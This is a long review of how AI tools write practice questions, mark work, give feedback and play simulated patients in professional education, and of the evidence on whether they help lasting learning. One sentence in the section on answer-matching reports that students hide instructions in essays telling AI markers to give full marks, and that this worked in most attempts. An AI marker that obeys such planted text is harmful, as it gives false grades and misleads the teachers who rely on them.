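# Risks to learning, validity and fairness when AI gives practice tests and feedback in professional education

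## Formative assessment in professional education and what AI does in it

Teachers and students use the results of formative assessment to improve learning, while the results of summative assessment decide a grade, progression to the next stage of a course, or a licence to practise. Students of medicine, nursing, pharmacy and law do a lot of formative work, such as practice questions, mock examinations, rehearsed interviews and drafts returned with comments. Some of this practice now uses language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. At any hour, a student can ask one for twenty questions on kidney disease, answer them, see the marks at once and ask why an answer was wrong.

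AI is attractive in formative assessment because practice material and expert comment used to be scarce. It also raises concerns about learning (whether good performance in practice lasts), validity (how far evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score) and fairness between groups of students. All three depend on how people use the results.

### Assessment by its use

Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, distinguished formative from summative assessment by purpose and effect, not timing. So a quiz in week two is summative if it counts towards the grade, while a mock examination in the last week is formative if the student uses it to find and correct a weakness.

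Sadler borrowed the management writer Ramaprasad's definition of feedback as "information about the gap between the actual level and the reference level" that someone then uses to alter the gap. The use matters most, because when a teacher records a mark and nobody acts on it, the result is what Sadler called "dangling data". A grade alone often ends up this way, since a student given 62% learns that there is a gap but very little about where it is. To close the gap, the learner has to know what good work looks like, compare the present attempt with that standard, and act on the difference. Sadler held that all three conditions must be met together, while the work is still under way. The long-run aim is self-monitoring, in which learners make the comparison without a teacher, as a solicitor must when drafting a contract alone.

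Sadler limited the theory to work that people judge on several criteria at once, such as an essay or an interview with a patient, and said it is less relevant where answers are either right or wrong. Much professional revision consists of right-or-wrong questions. Support for using them comes mainly from research into memory, described below.

Black and Wiliam (2009), in *Developing the theory of formative assessment*, define classroom practice as formative when someone elicits evidence of what students have achieved, interprets it, and uses it to decide the next step in teaching or learning. The decision must be likely to be better, or better founded, than it would have been without the evidence. A teacher, a classmate or the learner may make the decision, which may be to carry on as planned. Black and Wiliam rejected a definition based on good intentions alone because it would include a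 teacher who collected answers and never looked at them. They also rejected requiring proof of improvement, because hardly any practice would qualify when nobody can observe what the same student would have learned otherwise.

By this standard, the number of comments an AI tool gives is not evidence that the tool is formative. Students may not know how to act on a comment even when it is accurate, and Sadler (1998) warned teachers not to assume that they do.

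Whether feedback is formative or summative depends on how it is used. For example, a medical student interviews an actor playing a man with chest pain, and a tutor comments, "You asked where the pain was but not what brings it on." The comment is formative if the student uses it to practise the opening questions again. The same comment is summative if an examiner writes it on a score sheet and the student fails by the one mark lost for the missing question. It serves both purposes if the student then works from the score sheet before a resit. A tutor's comment that the student never reads serves neither. *AI-Assisted Formative Assessment in Clinical Education* (Nguyen, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI output, which can be formative in a coaching conversation, summative when it decides progression, and harmful when the learner accepts it as a verdict without question.

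### What is particular to training for a profession

A professional course usually leads to a licence, and the licensing examination shapes how students study long before they take it. In the United States, medical students take Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, typically in their second year, and law graduates take a bar examination. A large market in practice material has grown up around these examinations. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions* (Serra, Kaminske et al., 2025) reports that the two most popular Step 1 question banks, UWorld and AMBOSS, have about 3,500 questions each. One popular deck of digital flashcards for Step 1 has more than 30,000 cards, which some students try to master in 18 months to two years. Medical educators call this kind of material a "parallel curriculum". Questions written by language models add to a supply that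 medical schools have never controlled.

Most of this material consists of multiple-choice items. Each item has a stem containing the case and the question, a correct option called the key, and wrong options called distractors. Suppose a man has developed a dry cough since starting ramipril for high blood pressure, and the question is how best to change his treatment. The key is losartan, which lowers blood pressure by a different mechanism and seldom causes the cough. The distractors are lisinopril, a cough suppressant and an antibiotic. Each distractor should attract students who make a particular mistake. A student who picks lisinopril may remember that ramipril causes coughing but not know that lisinopril, which is in the same class of drugs, does too. Good distractors therefore let a teacher or a machine give feedback on the likely mistake.

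Professions also examine what candidates can do. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move through timed stations and perform a clinical task at each. An examiner scores them using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Some criteria are what Sadler called sharp, meaning they are either met or not, such as whether the student asked about allergies. Others are fuzzy, such as whether the explanation suited this patient, and the examiner must judge how well the student met them. Rehearsing for these stations is expensive because somebody has to play the patient and somebody competent has to watch.

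A pharmacist who misses a drug interaction can injure a patient, and a lawyer who misses a filing deadline can lose the client's case. Serra and colleagues call clinical practice these students' "true final exam". A practice score that overstates competence misleads the student, but a patient or client may be the one harmed.

### Why practice tests help memory

Retrieval practice is learning by recalling material from memory, as in a practice test, instead of rereading it. It is the main reason to want more practice tests, and the evidence for it predates language models by many decades.

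*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* describes the basic experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, which study the same material. One group then studies it again while the other takes a test on it for the same length of time. Later, both groups take a final test. Because both groups spend equal time on the material, extra exposure cannot explain an advantage for the group that took the first test.

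Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, ran an experiment with 120 undergraduates and two short prose passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student reread one passage and wrote down everything they could recall of the other. Five minutes later, recall was 81% for the reread passage and 75% for the tested one. After two days, recall was higher for the tested passage, at 68% against 54%, and after a week it was 56% against 42%.

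A second experiment varied the dose across three learning conditions, with 180 students in total. At the end of the session, the students said how well they expected to remember the passage in a week.

| Learning condition | Average times read | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week | Expected memory (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four study periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Three study periods, one test | 10.3 | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
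| One study period, three tests | 3.4 | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, the students who had read the passage fourteen times were the most confident but remembered the least on the delayed test. A single practice test accounted for most of the gain, and the further five points from two more tests could have been due to chance in groups of thirty. The students received no feedback at any stage, so the gain came from recall itself. Any benefit from an AI tool's comments would be additional and needs its own evidence. The five-minute results also matter for evaluating study tools, because a test given straight after practice can favour the weaker method.

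The two passages, each under 300 words, contain far less material than a medical degree, but the effect has held up well elsewhere. Serra and colleagues cite meta-analyses, which pool many studies, that found an average advantage of about half a standard deviation, both overall and in real classrooms. That would move an average student to roughly the 69th percentile. When the final test asks students to apply what they learned in a new way, the average advantage falls to 0.40 standard deviations.

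There is good evidence that organised quizzing helps medical students, but weaker evidence for what they do alone. *A Systematic Review of Spaced Repetition, Retrieval Practice, and Academic Performance* (Luu and Severance, 2026) covered 21 studies, of which ten showed a clear benefit and none showed harm. One of the stronger results came from a study of 140 clinical-year students that compared spaced quizzes on heart tracings with ordinary teaching. The quizzed students scored 0.90 and 1.53 standard deviations above two control groups, although students were assigned by training site rather than at random. Studies of voluntary flashcard use gave mixed results, and some that measured use from software records found no link with examination scores. Luu and Severance judged most of these observational studies to be at serious risk of bias. Keen students do more flashcards and would probably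 have scored well anyway.

Serra and colleagues argue that recall practice helps most when it demands the same thinking as the examination, so a student who drills isolated facts may still struggle with a question that has a page-long case and five plausible options. Students also make recall practice less effective when, for instance, they look up an answer they are unsure of or drop a flashcard after one success. A tool that writes new cases on demand can match practice to the examination, but it does not by itself stop students from looking up answers and may make that easier.

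### Four jobs for a language model

A language model can write items, mark answers, comment on work, or play a patient or client.

A model needs at least a topic to write test items, and a teacher will usually add lecture notes, a learning objective and the exam format. The model then produces a stem, options, a key and often an explanation of why each option is right or wrong. A teacher can review the items before students see them and withdraw one later if the answers look odd. Students who ask for questions on their own skip both checks. In September 2026 OpenAI promoted interactive quizzes in ChatGPT, its general chatbot, as a quick way to model retrieval practice. The prompt suggested in OpenAI's *Issue 5* (2026), a newsletter for educators, has the chatbot ask one question at a time, wait for the answer before giving feedback, and follow a wrong answer with a brief explanation and another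 try. This order preserves the act of recall, but students have to notice for themselves if the key is wrong.

Marking compares a student's answer with a standard and produces a score, sometimes one per criterion. Ordinary software has marked multiple-choice tests against a fixed key for decades, but language models are useful for marking free text. The test-preparation company Kaplan includes an essay grader in its course for the American bar examination. According to Kaplan's *AI Bar Exam Study Tools*, the grader compares an essay with high-scoring model essays on legal analysis, rule application, structure and issue spotting, which means finding the legal questions in a set of facts. It returns a score with comments instantly, for any number of essays. Kaplan says its bar experts vet the tools, but instant grading leaves no time for an expert to check each grade before the student receives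 it. A law school running its own grader could have a teacher mark a sample of essays without seeing the machine's scores, then compare the two sets of scores.

Comments need more context than marks do: the work, the criteria and ideally what the student was trying to achieve. *A Practical Guide for Supporting Formative Assessment and Feedback Using Generative AI* (Prompiengchai, Narreddy and Joordens, 2025) distinguishes comments on the task, on the process and on the learner's self-regulation. For a bar essay, these might be "you missed the limitation period", "list the dates before you start writing", and "what would have told you that time mattered here?" The guide criticises research on AI feedback for mostly scoring accuracy and coherence without separating these levels. A teacher can edit a comment before the student sees it, or go through it with the student afterwards. Nguyen recommends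 that teachers first practise on an AI critique among themselves, sorting what is accurate from what is missing or misleading, and then turn the result into questions for the student.

The last job is to produce a virtual patient, which the student interviews. The model first receives a case file containing the complaint, the history, sometimes a mood, and facts that the patient should reveal only if asked. It then answers the student's questions, and the system may keep a transcript. Andrew O'Malley's SimPatient project at the University of St Andrews uses OpenAI's models in this way because the timetable allows few sessions with standardised patients, the people who usually play the part. OpenAI's *Practice Before the Stakes Are Real* (2026), a supplier's account of its own product in use, describes students choosing a case, following clues and working towards a diagnosis to prepare for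 meeting real patients. A teacher can approve the case file beforehand and read any transcript afterwards, but nobody checks the model's answers during the conversation, so a symptom it invents reaches the student as part of the case. Law students can interview a simulated client in the same way, for example one who fails to mention a second contract.

One product may do several of these jobs in a single session, so an error in one can affect the others. For example, if the model playing the patient denies an allergy listed in the case file, the student may be marked down for missing it and then receive lengthy feedback on how to ask about allergies.

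### General chatbots and tools tied to a course

Prompiengchai and colleagues sort the tools into general models, models adapted to a subject, and models built into a teaching platform. For students, the practical difference is what the answers draw on. A general chatbot uses its training, whatever the student pastes in and, in many products, a web search. The quality of its answers depends partly on how well the student writes the prompt. For a tool restricted to course material, the developer connects the model to chosen documents, such as lectures, national guidelines or an approved question bank, and writes most of the instructions in advance.

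Suppose two nursing students ask how often to check a patient's blood pressure after surgery, one using a general chatbot and the other a tool restricted to the course materials. The chatbot may give a schedule from another country's hospitals. The restricted tool should give the schedule that the course teaches, and the teacher can look up the page it came from. But restricting the sources doesn't prevent errors in reasoning, so the model can still misread a slide or write a distractor that happens to be correct. It also passes on any mistake in the slides.

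### How widely students use these tools

Surveys of AI use tend to lump revision together with other study. Sulaiman (2026), in *Medical students' knowledge, attitudes, and practices regarding artificial intelligence*, surveyed 575 medical students in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq between November 2025 and January 2026. Homework and assignments were the most frequent use, at 56.5%. That category may include practice questions, but it also covers having a chatbot write the assignment, which involves no retrieval from memory. Marshall (2026), in *Using generative AI to support revision and learning*, a guide in the Royal College of Pharmacy's journal, names ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and cites a figure of 35% of the public using generative AI monthly. Pharmacy students' use could differ considerably, because they are younger and have examinations to pass.

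The Kurdish students most often named fear of over-reliance as a barrier to using AI (53.2%). Only 19.7% had attended a workshop on AI in healthcare and medical education, and 77.7% got their information about AI from the internet and social media.

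## Better practice scores and lasting learning

In their 2015 review *Learning Versus Performance*, the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork distinguished performance from learning. Performance is what a teacher or student can observe and measure during practice or just after it. Learning is a relatively lasting change in knowledge or skill, which shows in what people remember later and can use in new situations. Practice scores can easily lead people to confuse the two, which can move in opposite directions. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, the students who reread a passage were ahead after five minutes but behind a week later.

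Students can usually use a language model during practice but not in the examination. A score is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the student worked without help and some time had passed since practice. A test taken without AI ten minutes after practice still measures what Soderstrom and Bjork call performance rather than learning, and much of the research on AI relies on such tests.

A drop in score when a student works without a chatbot is not by itself evidence that the chatbot harmed learning, because any aid that supplies answers will produce such a drop. Suppose a pharmacy student answers 18 of 20 questions on drug interactions with a chatbot open, then 9 of 20 similar questions alone two weeks later. That 9 has to be compared with the later score of a similar student who practised without the chatbot. If that student scores 11, the chatbot did harm, but if that student scores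 7, it helped.

### The argument for harm

The argument against AI help in practice is that lasting learning depends on effortful recall, and help on demand reduces that effort. Because the help also keeps practice scores high, neither the student nor the teacher notices the loss or sees a reason to change anything. If all of this is true, students who practise with AI will be less well prepared than those who practise without it, despite appearing better prepared.

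The mechanism behind the claim about effort is cognitive offloading, which means using an external aid to make a task less mentally demanding. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, give writing notes, using a calculator and using a search engine as examples. Offloading is often sensible. For example, a nurse who works out an infusion rate on a calculator is less likely to give the wrong dose. It becomes a problem when students offload the skill that the exercise should strengthen, such as when a student nurse preparing for a mental arithmetic test uses a calculator for every practice question.

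Effortful recall works better than rereading, but learning doesn't require it. Roediger and Karpicke's students who only reread a passage still remembered some of it a week later. A student therefore loses out if AI replaces recall, but may gain if it replaces twenty minutes of searching through a badly indexed textbook. The rest of the argument depends on what people do when they have AI available.

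### When assisted scores mislead

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. Students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, with GPT Tutor, or without AI. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4, but GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints designed by teachers and to withhold the answer. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

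Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On a later examination without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% below those who had never had AI, while students who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as those who had never had it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, converted the deficits to 0.19 standard deviations for GPT Base and 0.01 for GPT Tutor. A deficit of 0.19 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

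Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the open chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. The results for GPT Tutor support this, since the same model did little or no harm when it withheld answers. But the teachers' hints may also have improved its help, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of withholding answers.

Practice grades more than doubled with GPT Tutor, yet the students who used it did no better in the examination than classmates who had practised without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have ranked GPT Tutor far ahead, GPT Base second and ordinary practice last. Bassner and colleagues (2026), whose trial Contractor and Reyes summarise, found a similar pattern among 275 programming students in Munich. Students with ChatGPT or a purpose-built tutor did better on a 90-minute exercise, but neither group learned more than the control group, as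 measured by a supervised test without AI.

In *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students*, Kalam, Masoud and colleagues (2025) report a small trial run at Georgetown University in April 2025. They randomly assigned 33 first-year students to answer ten multiple-choice questions using ChatGPT (GPT-4), other online sources such as Google and PubMed, or the school's lectures and textbooks. A week later, everyone took the same quiz with no resources. The average score fell from 9.6 to 6.2 out of 10 in the ChatGPT group, from 9.1 to 5.6 in the online group, and from 6.6 to 4.4 in the group using school materials.

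The ChatGPT group had a near-perfect score with the model but averaged 62% a week later. That was still the highest average of any group, so the drop is not evidence of harm. The result is not good evidence of benefit either, since differences of this size could easily arise by chance in groups of ten to twelve (p = 0.118). Kalam and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 43% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed, and would have needed 72 students for an 80% chance. Students also took no quiz before the trial, so some may have known more from the start. The ChatGPT group had the model for only one 15-minute quiz, which is closer to looking up answers than to a course of study.

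Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured how far scores earned with help overstate what people can do alone. They had 124 American adults, all with degrees, solve puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. During the middle 20 minutes, some could see where one object belonged in exchange for a small penalty. This help came from a simulation that was always right, not from a language model. When the researchers used scores from this period to predict later unaided scores, the predictions for people who had asked for help were too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute, or about 6% of their actual rate. The predictions for everyone else were slightly too low. A single formula for predicting examination scores from practice scores would therefore overestimate the scores of students who had relied on help.

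### Effort and giving up

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI help reduces effort as well as scores. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave the group three more problems. The control group did all the problems without AI. Participants could skip any problem and lost no money for skipping or answering incorrectly.

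| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. This rule helped to remove 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the control group lost more of its weak members. The next experiment used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipping also shrank and could be due to chance. The reading experiment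 found clear differences in both measures.

In the larger fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. These gaps may partly reflect existing differences in skill, so they don't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. People who had AI but said they never used it solved 89%, well above the control group. Unused AI is unlikely to have improved their scores, so stronger solvers probably chose to do without it. The pretest of three easy problems did not detect this difference, and it may also have missed weaknesses among the people who asked for answers.

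Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people gave up sooner. Instant answers may change how long people expect a problem to take, so that ordinary work feels slow. People who never struggle alone may also not find out what they are capable of. The experiments tested neither explanation. All three measured unaided work minutes after the AI was removed, when annoyance at losing it could also have contributed. The researchers say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

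Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment measured effort more finely, as the share of time people spent reasoning before they asked for help. People with a higher share improved more. An extra minute of reasoning alone, out of twenty, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. The number of requests had no such relationship with improvement. So asking for several hints after thinking hard may do no harm, but asking immediately, even once, may mean skipping the reasoning that helps people improve.

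This too is a correlation, because people chose when to ask for help. The experiment randomized only the price of help, which had weak effects. People with cheap help improved less on average than those with none, but the evidence for a difference was slight, and all groups were equally accurate at the end. People with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had help.

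### Gains that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes measured learning both without AI and after a delay. In spring 2025 they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in half the rooms, chosen at random, were allowed to use AI and were given ChatGPT with the GPT-4o model. About 70% of them used it. Everyone took a short test without AI straight afterwards, then returned about a week later for a longer test and another essay, again without AI. The students did not know that more assessments would follow, and only 5% had looked anything up in between.

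Students in the rooms with AI scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group on the immediate test, where the control average was 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher, with a control average of 50.0%, and their unaided essays were better by 0.24 standard deviations. Both delayed gains narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068 and 0.083). They are in some ways more trustworthy than the immediate gain, because some students, more of them in the AI group, broke the rules during the immediate test, and nobody reported cheating a week later. Excluding the students who admitted breaking the rules reduces the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations.

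The gain occurred even though students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Writing less should have reduced the effort that builds memory. Most used ChatGPT to explain things. The gain seems inconsistent with the general claim that help on demand reduces useful effort, at least when students study for a fixed period. In ordinary coursework, they can stop early. Contractor and Reyes stress that they estimated the effect of AI with study time held constant, and that many students probably use AI to save time.

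They also read the chat logs and sorted the users by how they used the model. The 61% who only worked with the model, mostly by asking for explanations, scored 0.34 standard deviations above the control group on the immediate test and 0.24 above it a week later. The 9% who had the model do the work submitted essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. When they wrote on their own a week later, they scored 0.14 below the control group. The rest did some of both. The contrast fits the theory well, but the 9% amounts to about seven students, and they chose to use AI that way, so their lower scores may reflect less interest in blockchain.

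The students were poor judges of how AI affected their learning. Those who had used AI knew slightly more than the control group but did not rate their knowledge any higher. At the end of the study, the control group guessed that AI would have raised their scores on the delayed test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real effect.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier trials that compared students with and without AI on unaided tests. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This average includes the loss that Bastani and colleagues found with GPT Base, which was not the typical result. The trials provide little evidence on retention, because only one is listed with a separate delayed test. In that trial, by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), 69 children and teenagers learned to program. Those with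 OpenAI's Codex did far better than the others during training, no better straight afterwards, and perhaps slightly better a week later.

### Law students in Minnesota

Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, four law professors at the University of Minnesota, predicted that AI would do harm but found the opposite. In autumn 2025 they randomly assigned about 100 second- and third-year law students to two groups and gave both the same problem, about restrictions that stay attached to goods after a sale. The study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's commentary on their 2026 paper, describes the four tasks.

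| Task | Time allowed | Who had AI | Material to hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo setting out the legal rule | 75 minutes | One group | Five legal sources |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions | 10 minutes | Nobody | None |
| Write a memo applying the rule to a client's case | 60 minutes | Nobody | The student's own first memo |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everybody | The second memo |

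Students with AI wrote opening memos that were 50% to 70% better than those of students without it, and finished faster, according to Minnesota Law's summary, *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. They then wrote better memos on the client's case, when neither group had AI, and showed no loss of comprehension on the closed-book questions.

Schwarcz explained the carry-over in an American Arbitration Association interview, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. The advantage on the client's case disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of each student's opening memo. He infers that AI helped students understand the rule better, and that they then applied this understanding. A simpler explanation is that students may just have had better notes, since they could consult their opening memo while writing about the client, and one group had produced theirs with AI. Better notes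 would help even a student who understood the rule no better. The closed-book questions are a cleaner test of what students had learned, and the reported finding on those was that AI did no harm. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not immediately reduce learning, but weaker evidence that it improved learning.

The students with AI also had instructions to upload the sources, ask for the rule, check the output by reading the sources themselves, and ask about anything unclear. This is more disciplined than pasting in a question and copying the reply. The experiment took about three hours, so it could not measure what anyone remembered later. Schwarcz said there are no data yet on long-term effects. He regards these as the biggest risk because students will forget most of the law they study but need to keep the skill of learning it. He remains wary of first-year students using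 AI too early.

The results for AI were weaker in the final task, when everyone revised with Gemini. Students with poor drafts tended to improve them, while those with strong drafts often made theirs worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that made their careful wording less precise, though he called this speculation. Some of the pattern could also arise without AI. A memo's mark depends partly on luck, so the highest-scoring memos will tend to score lower on a new version, and the lowest will tend to score higher. No group revised without AI, so the trial cannot separate this effect from damage done by the model. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, the researchers concluded overall that the effect of AI depends on when and how students get it.

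### The Tamil Nadu pharmacology study

The most striking figures in favour of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention* (Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues, 2026), a study of second-year students at Kanyakumari Government Medical College in southern India. The students learned about aminoglycosides, a group of antibiotics, from textbooks. At least a month later, they learned about another group, the quinolones, with ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's NotebookLM. Each time they had a 15-minute lecture and an hour of private study, and took tests of 15 very short written answers. The averages below are for the 95 students who took every test.

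| Average score out of 30 | Aminoglycosides, textbooks | Quinolones, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before studying | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Straight afterwards | 21.8 | 25.5 |
| One week later | 12.6 | 19.2 |
| One month later | 7.9 | 15.7 |

Padmavathi and colleagues report that, a month after studying, students retained 61.4% of their knowledge when they had used AI and 35.9% when they had used textbooks. These percentages are the score at one month divided by the score straight after studying, for the 99 students who took the one-month tests on both topics, so they include what students already knew before studying. Subtracting the starting scores widens the gap. Students kept about 11 of the 21 marks they had gained with AI, but only 1.5 of the 15 they had gained with textbooks.

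The comparison cannot show that AI caused this difference. The study did not randomize students, and the AI session always came second. By then, students had already been through the whole cycle of tests once and knew how the delayed ones worked. The sessions also covered different drugs, and the tests had no common scale of difficulty. Students may have started with a lower score on quinolones because they knew less about them or because the test was harder. Quinolones might also be easier to remember, or might have come up in other teaching that month. Only the AI session included coaching in how to ask questions, so its benefit could partly reflect better study technique.

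Revision between tests is a further problem. Padmavathi and colleagues did not restrict or record AI use after the study session, and they acknowledge that students may have revised with it. Scores at one month were about twice as spread out after AI as after textbooks, with standard deviations of 8.2 and 4.0 marks. This could be because some students revised and others did not, or because AI suited some students much better than others.

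In discussion groups, some students who remembered more said they had asked repeated follow-up questions, while some who remembered less said they had only read or copied answers. This matches what Contractor and Reyes saw, but Padmavathi and colleagues had picked the students for their high or low scores, and the students described their habits only afterwards. Padmavathi and colleagues say that their results do not establish cause, and they recommend a randomised trial in which each student uses both methods and the topics switch between groups.

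Better-designed trials with medical and dental students do exist, and Contractor and Reyes summarise four. All four compared randomly assigned groups on tests without AI:

- Gan and colleagues (2024) had 110 third-year medical students in China review orthopaedics for a week. Those with ChatGPT-4 scored 0.40 standard deviations higher than those with ordinary internet resources.
- Kavadella and colleagues (2024) gave 70 second-year dental students in Cyprus an unannounced test after an assignment on radiation biology. The ChatGPT group scored 0.52 higher than the group that had searched the literature.
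- Huang and colleagues (2025) trained 187 dental students in China in operative skills for a week. Adding ChatGPT-3.5 to instructional videos raised scores in a virtual-reality assessment by 0.67.
- Ba and colleagues (2024) found no difference among 77 medical interns in paediatric cardiology, but both groups scored close to the maximum, which left little room for one.

These findings are stronger grounds for optimism about professional students than the Tamil Nadu figures. They also show that a benefit is possible in skills as well as factual knowledge, but not how long it lasts.

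### What separates helpful from harmful use

The evidence partly supports the argument that AI help harms learning. Practice scores overstate what students can do alone, whether or not they have learned less. Help can replace useful effort, particularly when students can get a finished answer by asking for it, but it does not have to. The Middlebury undergraduates used the time they saved for reading, and the Minnesota law students had to check the model's output against the sources.

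The difference seems to be whether the student still does the thinking that the later test requires. For example, two students preparing for a bar examination might get the same question on hearsay, the rule that limits evidence about what someone said outside court. One pastes the question into a chatbot and reads a clear explanation. The other wrongly decides that the statement is admissible, writes down why, and then asks the chatbot which part of the reasoning is wrong. Both students see the right answer, but only the second has practised working it out and has a mistake of their own to correct.

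Most comparisons of this kind are weak evidence because students choose their own habits. Experiments that randomly select which students to steer towards particular habits are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes identify six in which researchers gave learners the same AI tool but pushed some towards using it to learn. Four raised later test scores, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. Their methods included a tutor that withheld answers, a set sequence of prompts and a requirement to take notes. The other two did not raise scores. In one of these, Franco and colleagues (2026) gave university students in Nottingham brief written advice on using ChatGPT to learn Esperanto. The students pasted in fewer questions but did no better in the test. Changing how students use the tool can therefore help, but students who appear to use it better do not always learn more.

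Strömberg and colleagues (2026), also cited by Contractor and Reyes, found that Chinese secondary students who used AI did worse in examinations mainly if they were among the fastest to finish their homework. Those who took as long as classmates without AI did just as well in the examinations. If a medical student uses AI to finish an hour of practice questions in twenty minutes, how much they learn may depend largely on how they use the other forty.

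### From schools and volunteers to professional students

The clearest evidence of harm comes from studies of Turkish teenagers doing mathematics and American adults doing fractions for a fixed payment. A medical student preparing for a licensing examination has more reason to learn, which should make copying less attractive, at least when the student isn't exhausted or behind. Liu and colleagues also used short problems that most participants could already do, whereas professional students must learn a great deal of new material, for which a good explanation may be more useful.

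The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* reports no statistically significant differences in the effect of AI between disciplines, types of task, lengths of study or model versions. This gives some reason to expect results from other university courses to apply to professional ones, though there may be differences that the meta-analysis did not detect.

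Within a profession, the effect may depend on how much a person already knows. Autor and colleagues (2026), whom Contractor and Reyes cite, found that senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. The Minnesota students had already completed at least a year of law school. Neither result gives much reassurance about first-term students, who know less and so are less able to check an answer, and who would be harmed more by skipping the basics.

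AI companies also replace models faster than researchers can publish trials of them. Midwest Frontier AI points out that Google had already replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro when the Minnesota paper came out. A newer model should make fewer mistakes and explain better, which would help students who want explanations, but it will also write better essays for students who don't want them.

The gap in time may be the hardest to bridge. The longest delay was about a week in the randomised trials described here and a month in the non-randomised Tamil Nadu study. Step 1 covers material that some American medical students first studied more than a year earlier, and they will need to remember much of it for even longer.

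## Matching the expected answer and understanding it

A student can pass a test without help, months after practising, and still not understand the answers. A pharmacy student who correctly predicts what a new drug will do may have worked it out from how the drug acts or just recognised the question. Answer-matching means giving the response that a scorer (a fixed answer key, an examiner or a language model) accepts, without the reasoning that the response should show.

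Whether a response counts as answer-matching depends on the construct, which is the knowledge or ability that examiners want an assessment to measure. If a question asks for the normal range of a blood test, a student who learned the range by rote has the knowledge the examiners want to measure. But a student is answer-matching if the question is meant to test whether they can adjust a treatment and they get it right only by remembering that question and its answer.

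Cheating differs from matching the expected answer because it breaks a rule, usually knowingly. A student might, for example, buy leaked questions or hide an instruction in an essay telling an AI marker to give full marks. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines mark law answers, cites research in which such hidden instructions worked in 56.9% of attempts on average against AI markers using rubrics. A student who matches answers may break no rule and sincerely believe that they understand the subject.

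Experienced professionals also answer quickly without visible reasoning, because they recognise patterns. A pharmacist who glances at a chart and expects two drugs to interact has learned to do so from features that matter to patients, and can usually explain why and slow down when a case doesn't fit. A student who has only drilled practice questions may instead have learned patterns in the questions, such as that the longest option is often correct.

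A teacher or course that teaches to the test can lead students to match answers, but doesn't necessarily do so. If an OSCE station requires student nurses to give an injection, practising injections for the station also prepares them for the ward.

### Why practice scores can lose their meaning

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. Campbell thought achievement tests could be useful where teaching aimed at general competence, but not where the scores became the goal. In one of his examples, a programme in Texarkana, in the United States, paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved,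 and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

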